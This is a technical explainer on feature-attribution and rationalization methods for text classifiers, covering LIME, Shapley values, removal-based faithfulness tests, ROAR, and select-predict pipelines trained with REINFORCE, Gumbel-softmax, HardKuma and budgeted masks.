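Let zᵢ be 1 if a copy z contains word i and 0 if it doesn't, and let π(z) be the copy's weight. LIME picks the coefficients w that minimise

Σ π(z) × (p(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)²

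where the outer sum runs over the copies. It usually also limits the number of nonzero coefficients, so that the explanation stays short.

The weights can change the scores a great deal, even though the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose only "superb" and "wonderful" can be removed from the review, which leaves four possible copies. If all four have equal weight, LIME gives each word 0.225. If each copy missing one word has half the weight of the full text, and the copy missing both has a tenth, each word gets 0.10. Lowering that last weight to a hundredth reduces the scores to 0.03, close to the leave-one-out result.

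### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are words, and v(S) is the probability of the original prediction when only the words in the set S remain. The Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The formula is easier to understand as a story about order. Start with no words, add them one by one in a random order, and note how much the probability rises when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders.

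With the other eight words of the review always present, "superb" and "wonderful" can be added in only two orders. If "superb" comes first, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.93. If it comes second, it raises it from 0.93 to 0.95. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.43 and 0.02, which is 0.225. "Wonderful" gets the same score, so the two scores add up to 0.45, the total increase from adding both words.

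Integrated gradients also has this completeness property. According to *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022), it distinguishes Shapley-based scores from the original LIME's. Shapley values also give equal scores to players who contribute equally to every group. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) notes that no other division has all the properties that define Shapley values.

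The difficulty is the number of sets. Ten words have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, which a computer can work through, but 300 tokens have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. One remedy is to average over a small sample of random orders. Another is KernelSHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) presents as LIME with the hand-picked weights replaced by ones that recover Shapley values. It samples subsets and fits a linear model to them, with the constraint that the scores add up to the difference between the full text and the empty one. A subset with s of the n words has the weight

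(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. For 300 tokens, the subsets with just one token have about 75 times the total weight of all the subsets with 150. The weights are symmetric, so texts with nearly every word missing count as much as texts with nearly every word present. LIME's weights, by contrast, keep falling as more words disappear. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) shows that this difference substantially changes how the two methods divide non-linear effects among features.

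The table gives the cost of each method for a 300-token text. The sample sizes are illustrative.

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 301 |
| LIME with 1,000 copies | 1,000 |
| KernelSHAP with 1,000 subsets | about 1,000 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | about 30,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

For comparison, integrated gradients with 50 steps needs 50 forward and backward passes.

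### Redundant words and words that act together

Leave-one-out underrates redundant words like these and overrates words that only work in combination. Suppose a classifier gives "The script was not good" a 0.90 probability of being negative, with the following (invented) probabilities when words are missing:

| Words kept after "The script was" | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| not good | 0.90 |
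| not | 0.60 |
| good | 0.05 |
| none | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.85 and "good" a score of 0.30. These scores add up to 1.15, although removing both words lowers the probability by only 0.40. The Shapley values are 0.475 for "not" and −0.075 for "good", which add up to 0.40.

"Not" reversed the meaning of "good", and neither pair of scores shows this. The negative Shapley value for "good" is an average of two opposite effects, because "good" lowers the probability of "negative" when it stands alone and raises it after "not". A top-k% highlight based on the signed values would include "not" and might well omit "good", leaving a reader to guess what was negated. Shapley values divide the credit by a consistent rule, but a single number per word can't show that two words acted together.

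### The choices made by hand

A program can "remove" a word in several ways. It can delete the word and close the gap, replace it with a mask token, set its embedding to zero, or block the model's attention to that position. It can also fill the gap with likely words predicted by a language model and average the results. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared these five options by removing 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measuring how far accuracy fell. The tests used BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related model, on film-review sentences (SST-2) and sentence pairs (SNLI).

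Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from how it removed them. Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy least, and the better of the two beat the next option by up to 5.5 points. Zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2. Averaging over likely replacement words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option, even though it produces the most natural text. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that the input is further from the model's training data. Another explanation for the result with likely words is that a plausible substitute can add evidence of its own. For example, a language model may well fill the gap in "a ___ script" with "terrible".

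*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* averages the response's probability over every possible replacement for a token. It then divides the response's probability with the real token by that average and takes the logarithm as the token's score. The method has no settings to tune, but the exact average has a term for every token in the vocabulary. By contrast, KernelSHAP assumes that features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

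Users must also decide how much text to remove at a time. When a word spans several tokens, deleting one of them leaves a fragment. Removing whole phrases, or whole sentences in long prompts, takes fewer runs and keeps expressions like "not good" together, but it gives every word in the removed unit the same score.

LIME and sampled Shapley values depend on random sampling, so two runs on the same text can rank the words differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty. More samples reduce it but require more computation. Even with more samples, a simple linear model has no term for the interaction between "not" and "good".

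### How often the methods disagree

With so many choices, different methods often produce different highlights for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. Most of them counted it as disagreement when the top features, their order or their signs differed, and did not expect the scores themselves to match.

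Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement between LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. Their text model was an LSTM that sorted news items by topic, and they compared the 11 highest-scoring words, about a quarter of an average item. Most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank for fewer than 10 per cent of these words. This is a strict test, since two random rankings of 44 words would match at only about 2 per cent of ranks. When order was ignored, the plain gradient and input-times-gradient shared 61 per cent of their top words, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

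The removal methods' rankings did not cluster together. LIME's rankings had correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 with those of other methods, and KernelSHAP's only 0.2 to 0.4. On images, where both methods scored a limited number of large regions, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The number of units may explain some of this difference, because the same number of samples covers a few regions much better than dozens of words. However, Krishna and colleagues either ran the methods until the scores settled or used far more samples than earlier work recommended.

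Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Leave-one-out's 0.02 and the Shapley value of 0.225 for "superb" are both correct, because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing the word from the full text, while the Shapley value averages its effect over different combinations of the other words. Users still have to decide what to do when methods disagree. In a separate online study, 86 per cent of responses showed practitioners either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

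*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but agreement doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since two methods can share an error.

### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

When a method removes words, the probability may change because evidence is gone or because the input is now out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. The scores don't distinguish between these two causes.

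One reply is that removing a word really does change the fixed model's prediction, even if the resulting input is unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues accept this but argue that people misinterpret the score. Readers expect it to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output depends instead on things like the model's random initial weights and the settings its designers chose.

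For example, a BERT model might be trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To score the word "superb", a program replaces it with the mask token and runs the model again. The program scores every other word by replacing it with the same token, which never occurred in this training data. The model had no opportunity to learn a sensible output for the mask token, so its output is arbitrary, but it affects every word's score.

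Input reduction can reveal strange model behaviour. Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the prediction stayed the same. They used beam search, which follows several promising sequences of removals at once, to find the shortest inputs that kept the prediction. Their models, which predated BERT, answered questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), judged whether a second sentence follows from a first (SNLI), or answered questions about a picture (VQA). They shortened only the question or, for SNLI, the second sentence.

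Input reduction cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Reduced inputs averaged 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on VQA.

People could make little sense of these inputs. On SQuAD, crowd workers' F1 score fell from 80.6 with the original questions to 31.7 with the reduced ones, and on VQA their accuracy fell from 76.1 to 40.6 per cent. When they chose between a reduced input and one of equal length with words removed at random, they picked each about half the time. The fall was much smaller for some SNLI classes, and under 3 points for "neutral" pairs.

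Importance scores were also unstable as words were removed. In one question, removing a single supposedly unimportant word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important in the leave-one-out ranking.

Feng and colleagues attribute these results to the model, not the scoring method. Neural networks are overconfident, and normal training doesn't teach them to give uncertain outputs on nonsense. Feng's team therefore trained the models further to give uncertain outputs on reduced inputs. Accuracy barely changed, and the average length of reduced SQuAD questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. Five words is still short, however, and on SNLI the average rose only from 1.5 to 2.2.

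Another possibility is that some nonsensical fragments carry real statistical evidence. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found image classifiers that stayed confident with 95 per cent of the picture masked. They also found that a classifier could be trained and tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using border pixels alone. These pixels look meaningless but predict the label. A highlight made up of them may be faithful to a model that has learned the wrong thing, so implausibility alone doesn't show that a fragment works only because it is unfamiliar.

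### Retraining on the damaged data

One fix is to train a new model on inputs with the same parts missing. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) does this with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new model from scratch and measures its accuracy. If the attribution method found informative pixels, the new model should do worse than one trained on images with random pixels missing.

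In their control experiment, an ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7 per cent to 0.5 per cent when 90 per cent of the pixels were replaced at random. A model retrained on such images reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the original drop was due to the images being unfamiliar and not to lost information. In this retraining test, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random scores.

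ROAR can make a faithful method appear to have failed when the input contains redundant words. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful method may highlight only "great" because the original model relied on it, but once that word is masked, the retrained model can learn from "liked" instead.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, solve this by recalculating the scores after each round of masking and retraining, so that "liked" is masked next. They tested this recursive version on eight text datasets, masking another 10 per cent of tokens per round. On their scale, a method scores 0 if it does no better than random masking, and 100 if performance falls at once to its level with everything masked. No method was consistently best. For RoBERTa, for example, integrated gradients beat the plain gradient on SNLI (56.7 against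 50.7) but did far worse on one synthetic question-answering task (−27.9 against 34.0, with wide margins of error).

Retraining produces a different model from the one whose prediction needed explaining, so the test assesses a method on a type of model rather than on a particular model. The masking can also reveal the label. If the method masks "bad" in negative reviews, a review that still contains "bad" is probably positive, and the retrained model can exploit this. ROAR also requires scores for every training example, which makes the slowest removal methods the hardest to test. Madsen and colleagues considered it infeasible for Shapley values.

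Scores can also improve on ROAR without containing more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the score maps of image classifiers, which uses neither the model nor the data. In the version revised for a 2026 workshop, one kind of blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74.

The likely reason is the shape of what gets removed. When half of each bird photograph was deleted, a retrained model reached 71 per cent accuracy if the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 28 per cent if they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Song and colleagues tested only images. In text, a method that highlights unbroken phrases might gain a similar advantage, but this is a guess.

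### Models trained to accept masking

The alternative is to train the task model to handle missing words before explaining its predictions. Hase and colleagues add to each training batch a second copy of every input, with a random 50 to 95 per cent of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. When they later removed tokens at random, the models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the choice of replacement hardly mattered.

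Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, leave half of each training batch intact and mask the other half at random rates from 0% to 100%. On 16 datasets, RoBERTa lost no accuracy on complete texts, though training could take about twice as long. A statistical test on the model's internal states usually found no sign that masked inputs were unfamiliar, whereas it often found such signs without this training.

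They could then mask words in order of importance and measure the drop in performance without retraining. The table shows how many percentage points lower performance was than under random masking, averaged over all amounts of masking. bAbI-2 is a synthetic question-answering task. "Signed" scores distinguish words that support the label from words that oppose it, while "absolute" scores do not.

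| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search for the best masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Leave-one-out clearly beats the gradient methods on SST2, but only when its scores keep their sign. Ranking by signed score means the supporting words are masked first, and the opposing words that remain can push the model to the wrong label. On bAbI-2, leave-one-out has no advantage over integrated gradients. The test also favours leave-one-out by design, because both mask words and measure the effect on the output. No direct comparison shows that the special training made leave-one-out more faithful, because the measure is invalid on models without that training.

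This repair is the most convincing for text, because the model being explained is also the model being tested. But someone has to apply it before deployment, and Madsen and colleagues developed it for models like BERT, whose pretraining already includes a mask token. Extending it to large generative models is a separate problem.

### The same objection to the faithfulness measures

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also compare a complete text with one that has words removed, so unfamiliar inputs affect them too. For "did" in the Tesla question, sufficiency is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. Lower is better, so the single word scores better than the whole question, which would score 0.

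Hase and colleagues calculated both measures for LIME on ordinary BERT models and on ones they had trained to accept missing words. They averaged each measure over several highlight lengths.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, trained for removal | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, trained for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| BoolQ | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
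| Evidence Inference | −0.16 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| FEVER | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| MultiRC | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Comprehensiveness falls on every dataset, by about a third on BoolQ and FEVER. Sufficiency changes much less, except on SNLI. This is surprising because measuring sufficiency usually involves removing far more of the text. Hase and colleagues conclude that ordinary models make good scores too easy to get, because unfamiliar input easily pushes their confidence to an extreme. That probably explains part of the difference. But the columns compare different models, and training on fragments may also teach a model to rely on more words, which would lower comprehensiveness for a legitimate reason.

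Their results also raise doubts about using word scores to build highlights. They gave each method about 1,000 passes through the model per explanation and included a simple baseline that tried random highlights and kept the best. This baseline beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, though LIME more often won on comprehensiveness. A more careful search, which started from random highlights and kept any swap of words that helped, had the best average on sufficiency in all 10 comparisons and on comprehensiveness in 9. Searching directly for a highlight that does well on these measures therefore works better than scoring words one by one. But because the highlight was chosen for its score, a good score is not independent evidence of faithfulness, and the same is true after training directly on the measures.

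## The 2016 generator-encoder model: predicting from the selected words alone

Methods that remove words give fragments of text to a model that learned from complete texts. A select-predict pipeline avoids this mismatch by training its predictor on fragments. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the first neural pipeline of this kind, with a selector called the generator and a predictor called the encoder. Training requires only texts and their correct labels, so no one has to mark highlights. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) still follows the same basic design, though researchers have changed how the two parts train together.

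### The mask and its penalties

For each word in a text, the selector computes a probability of keeping it. It then draws a mask z, a list of Bernoulli variables with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. The selector is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so a word's probability can depend on the whole text.

In the simpler version, the coin tosses are independent once the selector has read the text x:

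p(z | x) = Πₜ p(zₜ | x)

In the recurrent version, each probability also depends on the choices made for earlier words. This helps the selector pick whole phrases and avoid choosing the same word twice.

The predictor, a separate network, then estimates the rating. If y is the correct rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, the cost of a mask is

cost(z) = (prediction from selected words − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

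The squared error is low when the selected words are enough for a good prediction. The λ₁ term penalizes each selected word. The λ₂ term penalizes each switch between selected and unselected words, so it favours unbroken phrases.

For the invented text "Superb and wonderful acting", the mask 1,0,1,1 selects three words and changes value twice, so its penalty is 3λ₁ + 2λ₂. In their main experiment, Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁. The table uses λ₁ = 0.0003.

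| Mask | Selected words | Switches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,0,1,1 | 3 | 2 | 0.0009 + 0.0012 = 0.0021 |
| 1,1,1,1 | 4 | 0 | 0.0012 + 0 = 0.0012 |
| 0,0,1,1 | 2 | 1 | 0.0006 + 0.0006 = 0.0012 |

Adding "and" to the highlight lowers the penalty, even if the word doesn't improve the prediction. With these settings, filling any gap of up to three words results in a lower penalty than leaving it open.

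### Why the mask blocks ordinary training

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. This works for the predictor, because its output varies smoothly with its parameters once the mask is fixed, but not for the selector. Suppose the selector keeps every word with a probability above 0.5, and a small change to a parameter raises the probability of "superb" from 0.62 to 0.63. The mask stays the same, so the cost does too. The gradient through a hard choice like this is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the choice flips (Wu, 2022, *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*).

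The expected cost, averaged over all the masks that the selector might draw, does vary smoothly with the selector's parameters:

E[cost] = Σ p(z | x) × cost(z)

The sum runs over all 2ⁿ masks for a text of n words, which is 16 masks for the four-word example and about 4 × 10⁴³ for a 145-word review. There is no general shortcut, because the predictor combines words in complex ways and its error on one mask can't be worked out from its errors on others.

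### REINFORCE and its noise

Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks, using a technique from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. The selector's parameters affect how likely a mask is, but not what it costs once drawn. The gradient with respect to these parameters is therefore

∇E[cost] = Σ cost(z) × ∇p(z | x)

Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, we can replace ∇p with p × ∇log p:

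∇E[cost] = Σ p(z | x) × cost(z) × ∇log p(z | x) = E[cost(z) × ∇log p(z | x)]

The last expression is an average over masks drawn by the selector, so a program can estimate it by drawing a few masks, running the predictor on each and averaging the results. The program averages the ordinary gradients over the same masks for the predictor's parameters.

The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose the selector keeps a word with probability q = 0.5, where q is the logistic function of a score s. The derivative of log p with respect to s is 1 − q = 0.5 if the selector keeps the word and −q = −0.5 if it doesn't. If the cost is 0.10 with the word and 0.12 without it, the true gradient is q(1 − q)(0.10 − 0.12) = −0.005, so training should raise s. But a single sample gives either 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 or 0.12 × (−0.5) = −0.06. Both are at least ten times too large in magnitude, and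 the first, which occurs half the time, has the wrong sign.

One remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average of recent costs. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because ∇log p averages to zero. With a baseline of 0.11, both samples in the example give a gradient of −0.005, the correct value.

A baseline helps less with long texts, because the update for every word depends on the loss for the whole mask. If the selector keeps "superb" along with a dozen useless words, the low loss makes all of them more likely to be selected next time. It takes many samples to separate the useful word from the others. Jain and colleagues likewise attribute the method's high variance to the huge number of possible highlights.

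### The beer-review experiment

The main test used reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where users rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth), taste and overall quality from 0 to 5 stars. The collection has about 1.58 million reviews, averaging 145 words each. In 994 of them, annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspect or aspects it described.

Beers rated highly on one aspect tend to be rated highly on the others, with an average correlation of 63.5 per cent between ratings. A model could therefore predict the smell rating from praise for the taste. To reduce this, Lei and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicted each aspect's rating from the other ratings, and kept the 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect where its errors were largest. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 50 per cent.

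They trained a separate pipeline for each remaining aspect and compared its highlights with those from two other models. One was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier, whose highlights were the words and word pairs with the highest weights. The other was a neural network with attention, whose highlights were the words with the highest attention weights. All the methods selected about 13 per cent of the text for appearance and 7 per cent for smell and palate. The table gives precision, the percentage of selected words that were in a sentence about the right aspect.

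| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Pipeline, independent choices | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Pipeline, recurrent choices | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The pipeline learned from ratings alone where a review discussed each aspect, and did so better than attention. However, the test measures only plausibility, and it is lenient. Any word in the right sentence counts as correct, even "the", and a highlight is not penalized for omitting the words that express the reviewer's opinion. Removing the reviews with strongly correlated ratings also made it easier for the pipeline to select words about the right aspect.

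The recurrent selector learned faster than the independent one but was only slightly more precise in the end. A pipeline that predicted all the ratings came close to the full-text network's mean squared error of 0.0087 while selecting few words. An SVM trained on the same amount of data had an error of 0.0154 with the full text.

Hiding text doesn't always reduce task performance. Lei and colleagues also used the pipeline to find similar questions on AskUbuntu, a technical support forum where posts contain a lot of irrelevant detail. They scored the search by mean average precision, which is higher when similar questions rank near the top. Searching with the full question bodies scored 53.0, while searching with only the words chosen by the recurrent selector scored 54.6 when it kept 11.6 per cent of them and 55.6 when it kept 32.8 per cent. Users' own titles scored highest, at 60.0.

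### Masks that allow gradients

Later work mostly replaced REINFORCE with masks that gradients can pass through. One way is to compute the mask from the selector's scores and random noise drawn from a fixed distribution. If this computation is smooth, the loss can be differentiated through it. Wu notes that this usually gives less noisy gradients than REINFORCE, which uses only the loss for each sampled mask and not how the loss would change with the mask.

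**Gumbel-softmax.** The selector gives each word one score for keeping it and another for dropping it. A program adds noise to each score, computed as −log(−log U) with U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Choosing the option with the higher noisy score is equivalent to tossing the selector's biased coin, but it is still a hard choice. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a smooth one. If g₁ and g₀ are the noisy scores for keeping and dropping, the mask value is

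m = exp(g₁/τ) / (exp(g₁/τ) + exp(g₀/τ))

The temperature τ controls how close m is to 0 or 1. If g₁ exceeds g₀ by 1, then m is 0.55 at τ = 5, 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature brings the mask closer to a real selection but makes the gradients less steady. Dai and Goebel start training at τ = 5 and gradually lower it to 0.1.

The soft mask never excludes a word completely, because m is never exactly zero. A mask value of 0.55, for example, passes a weakened version of the word to the predictor. The straight-through version solves this by giving the predictor a hard mask of zeros and ones and using the soft mask only to compute the gradient. This makes the gradient biased, because it comes from a different function than the one that produced the prediction. Wu reports that straight-through methods still work well in practice.

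**HardKuma.** Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, designed a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1 but still allows gradients. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of the distribution. A program then computes the mask value z in three steps:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which lies between 0 and 1.
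2. Stretch the range slightly, for example to run from −0.1 to 1.1, with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Set z to 0 if t is negative, to 1 if t is above 1, and otherwise to t.

With a = b = 0.5, for instance, u = 0.1 gives z = 0, u = 0.5 gives z = 0.575 and u = 0.9 gives z = 1. Across all draws of u, z is exactly 0 about 16 per cent of the time and exactly 1 about 21 per cent.

The probability of an exact zero has a simple formula, so a program can calculate the expected number of selected words and differentiate it without sampling. Bastings and colleagues use this to adjust the penalty weight λ₁ during training, rather than fixing it by hand, until the expected highlight length matches a chosen target. When they tried this with the original Bernoulli masks, training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

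On the beer reviews, with the same share of text selected, HardKuma had a precision of 98.1 per cent for appearance, 96.8 for smell and 89.8 for palate, compared with 94.8, 95.1 and 80.5 for the HardKuma paper's reimplementation of the 2016 model. HardKuma also did better on film-review sentences with five sentiment classes. With about 40 per cent of the text, its accuracy was 45.84 per cent, compared with 42.22 for the Bernoulli model and 47.4 for a model that read the full text.

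After training, HardKuma can still give a word a value between 0 and 1, in which case the predictor receives a weakened version of that word. A highlight that only marks the word as selected doesn't show this.

**Masks without sampling.** Attention can also produce exact zeros without any randomness. One such method, sparsemax, has exact gradients but doesn't let users set how many words to keep. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, add that control. Their selector gives each word a score sᵢ, and the mask is, in outline, the solution of this problem:

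maximise Σ sᵢzᵢ + r Σ zᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ²

where each zᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the values add up to at most a budget B. The r term rewards selecting neighbouring words. The squared term makes the solution change gradually with the scores, which allows ordinary gradient training.

Suppose the words of "Superb and wonderful acting" have scores of 1.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, with B = 2 and r = 0. The solution subtracts 0.35 from every score and clips the results to the range 0 to 1, giving the mask 1, 0, 0.55, 0.45. These values add up to 2, but three words have nonzero values because the budget limits the total weight of the words, not strictly their number.

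### How the training methods compare

Guerreiro and Martins trained each type of pipeline with five random seeds. The table gives average results, with the lowest and highest in brackets. Token F1 measures agreement with human highlights. "Budgeted mask" is their own method.

| Training method | Hotel reviews, task F1 | Beer reviews, squared error | Beer reviews, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, top-k% | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.018 | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) |
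| REINFORCE, contiguous | 0.62 (0.34–0.72) | 0.020 | 0.35 (0.18–0.42) |
| Gumbel-softmax, top-k% | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.026 | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) |
| Gumbel-softmax, contiguous | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) | 0.043 | 0.42 (0.41–0.42) |
| HardKuma | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.019 | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
| Sparsemax | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.019 | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) |
| Budgeted mask | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.017 | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

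The REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax selectors tended to keep either the whole text or nothing, as Jain and colleagues also found with REINFORCE. Guerreiro and Martins therefore fixed the selectors' highlight length at test time. This may have disadvantaged these methods, since their predictors had trained on highlights of other lengths. Subtracting a moving-average baseline from the REINFORCE costs didn't help on the hotel reviews, where task F1 with top-k% selection was 0.56.

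HardKuma's word selection varied much more between runs than its task performance suggests. In its best run on the beer reviews, its selections agreed with people's better than any other method's did, but in some runs it selected no words at all. The budgeted mask was more reliable on these reviews. On the hotel reviews, HardKuma agreed with people better than the budgeted mask did, with a token F1 of 0.52 against 0.37.

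A follow-up, *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024), shows how much a reward for selecting neighbouring words can matter. On the beer reviews, token F1 was 0.63 with the reward and 0.42 without it, while squared error was 0.020 with it and 0.017 without. People had marked whole sentences in these reviews, so a preference for unbroken text brings the highlights closer to theirs, though it apparently makes predictions slightly less accurate.

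### Choices made by hand

These methods train the selector, but their designers still decide what it should aim for and how it should learn.

| Choice | Requirements affected |
|---|---|
| Weights of the length and contiguity penalties | Faithfulness, because filler words can enter the highlight. Plausibility, because phrases are easier to read. Task performance, because the predictor receives less text. |
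| Target length | Plausibility and task performance. Also faithfulness, if the selector has to add words that the predictor doesn't need. |
| Independent or dependent choices for each word | Mainly plausibility, since dependent choices make it easier to select whole phrases. |
| Gradient estimator | Task performance, through how reliably training succeeds. Plausibility, as the varying agreement with people shows. Faithfulness, if the mask has fractional values. |

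The form of the length penalty matters as well as the target. Jain and colleagues penalise only selections that exceed the target, whereas Dai and Goebel penalise the squared difference from it in either direction. Suppose a 100-word review has a target of ten words, but five words contain all the evidence. Selecting only those five incurs no penalty under the first rule. The second rule penalises it as much as selecting 15, which pushes the selector towards adding five unnecessary words.

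Most of these methods apply the same target percentage to every text in a dataset, so a review with one relevant sentence gets as long a highlight as an equally long review that discusses the topic throughout.

### What the architecture guarantees

The predictor receives nothing from a word whose mask value is exactly zero, so replacing that word with any other while keeping the mask fixed can't change the prediction. This guarantee is the main advantage of pipelines over attribution algorithms.

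Whether the predictor uses only the selected words depends on where the masking happens. Dai and Goebel set the embeddings of unselected words to zero before the predictor processes them. In the model by Santos and colleagues, the predictor instead receives a single vector that pools the selected positions. If a network mixes information between words before this pooling, the vector for a selected word may contain information from unselected ones.

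The architecture guarantees that the predictor used no words outside the selection, but not that it used every selected word. The predictor can ignore a selected word, such as an "and" that the selector included only to avoid a switch penalty. Some descriptions therefore overstate the guarantee. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) says the design ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification, and Dai and Goebel similarly state that the selected features are the ones actually used.

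Unselected words can also affect the prediction indirectly, because the selector reads the whole text. Changing one of them may change the mask, and so what the predictor receives. Suppose a review calls a beer's smell "excellent" in one sentence and "disappointing" in another, and the selector keeps only "excellent". The highlight shows what the predictor read, but not why the selector left out the criticism. In the 2016 beer experiment, the selector had at least as many parameters as the predictor, which means that much of the model's processing happened before any words were selected. A selector might even compute the answer itself and select words that encode it for the predictor.

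The highlight may also leave out some of the evidence. Suppose the correct rating for the ten-word film review is 1, and the predictor gives 0.97 from "superb" alone and 0.98 from "superb" and "wonderful". Including "wonderful" lowers the squared error by 0.0005, from 0.0009 to 0.0004. But it also adds one selected word and two switches, which raise the penalty by 0.0015 when λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006. The objective is therefore lower without "wonderful", even though the word is good evidence.

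## How a selector can signal the answer instead of showing the evidence

Suppose a pipeline classifies film reviews. Its selector highlights one comma in every positive review and one full stop in every negative review, and its predictor answers "positive" for a comma and "negative" for a full stop. The predictor is always right, and sufficiency is 0 because the highlight alone preserves the prediction. But the highlight is not evidence for the prediction, since almost every review contains both marks.

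Researchers call it degeneration when a selector signals the answer instead of showing the evidence. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) defines it as encoding the label in trivial information, such as punctuation or position, instead of finding words that explain the label. In the paper's example, the selector picks the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that uses punctuation.

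### Why joint training allows this

The selector reads the whole review, so it can classify the review before selecting anything. The predictor trains only on highlights and will learn any link between highlights and labels that lowers its error. The training loss is the sum of the predictor's error and penalties for highlight length and for switches between selected and unselected words, and none of these terms depends on what the selected words mean.

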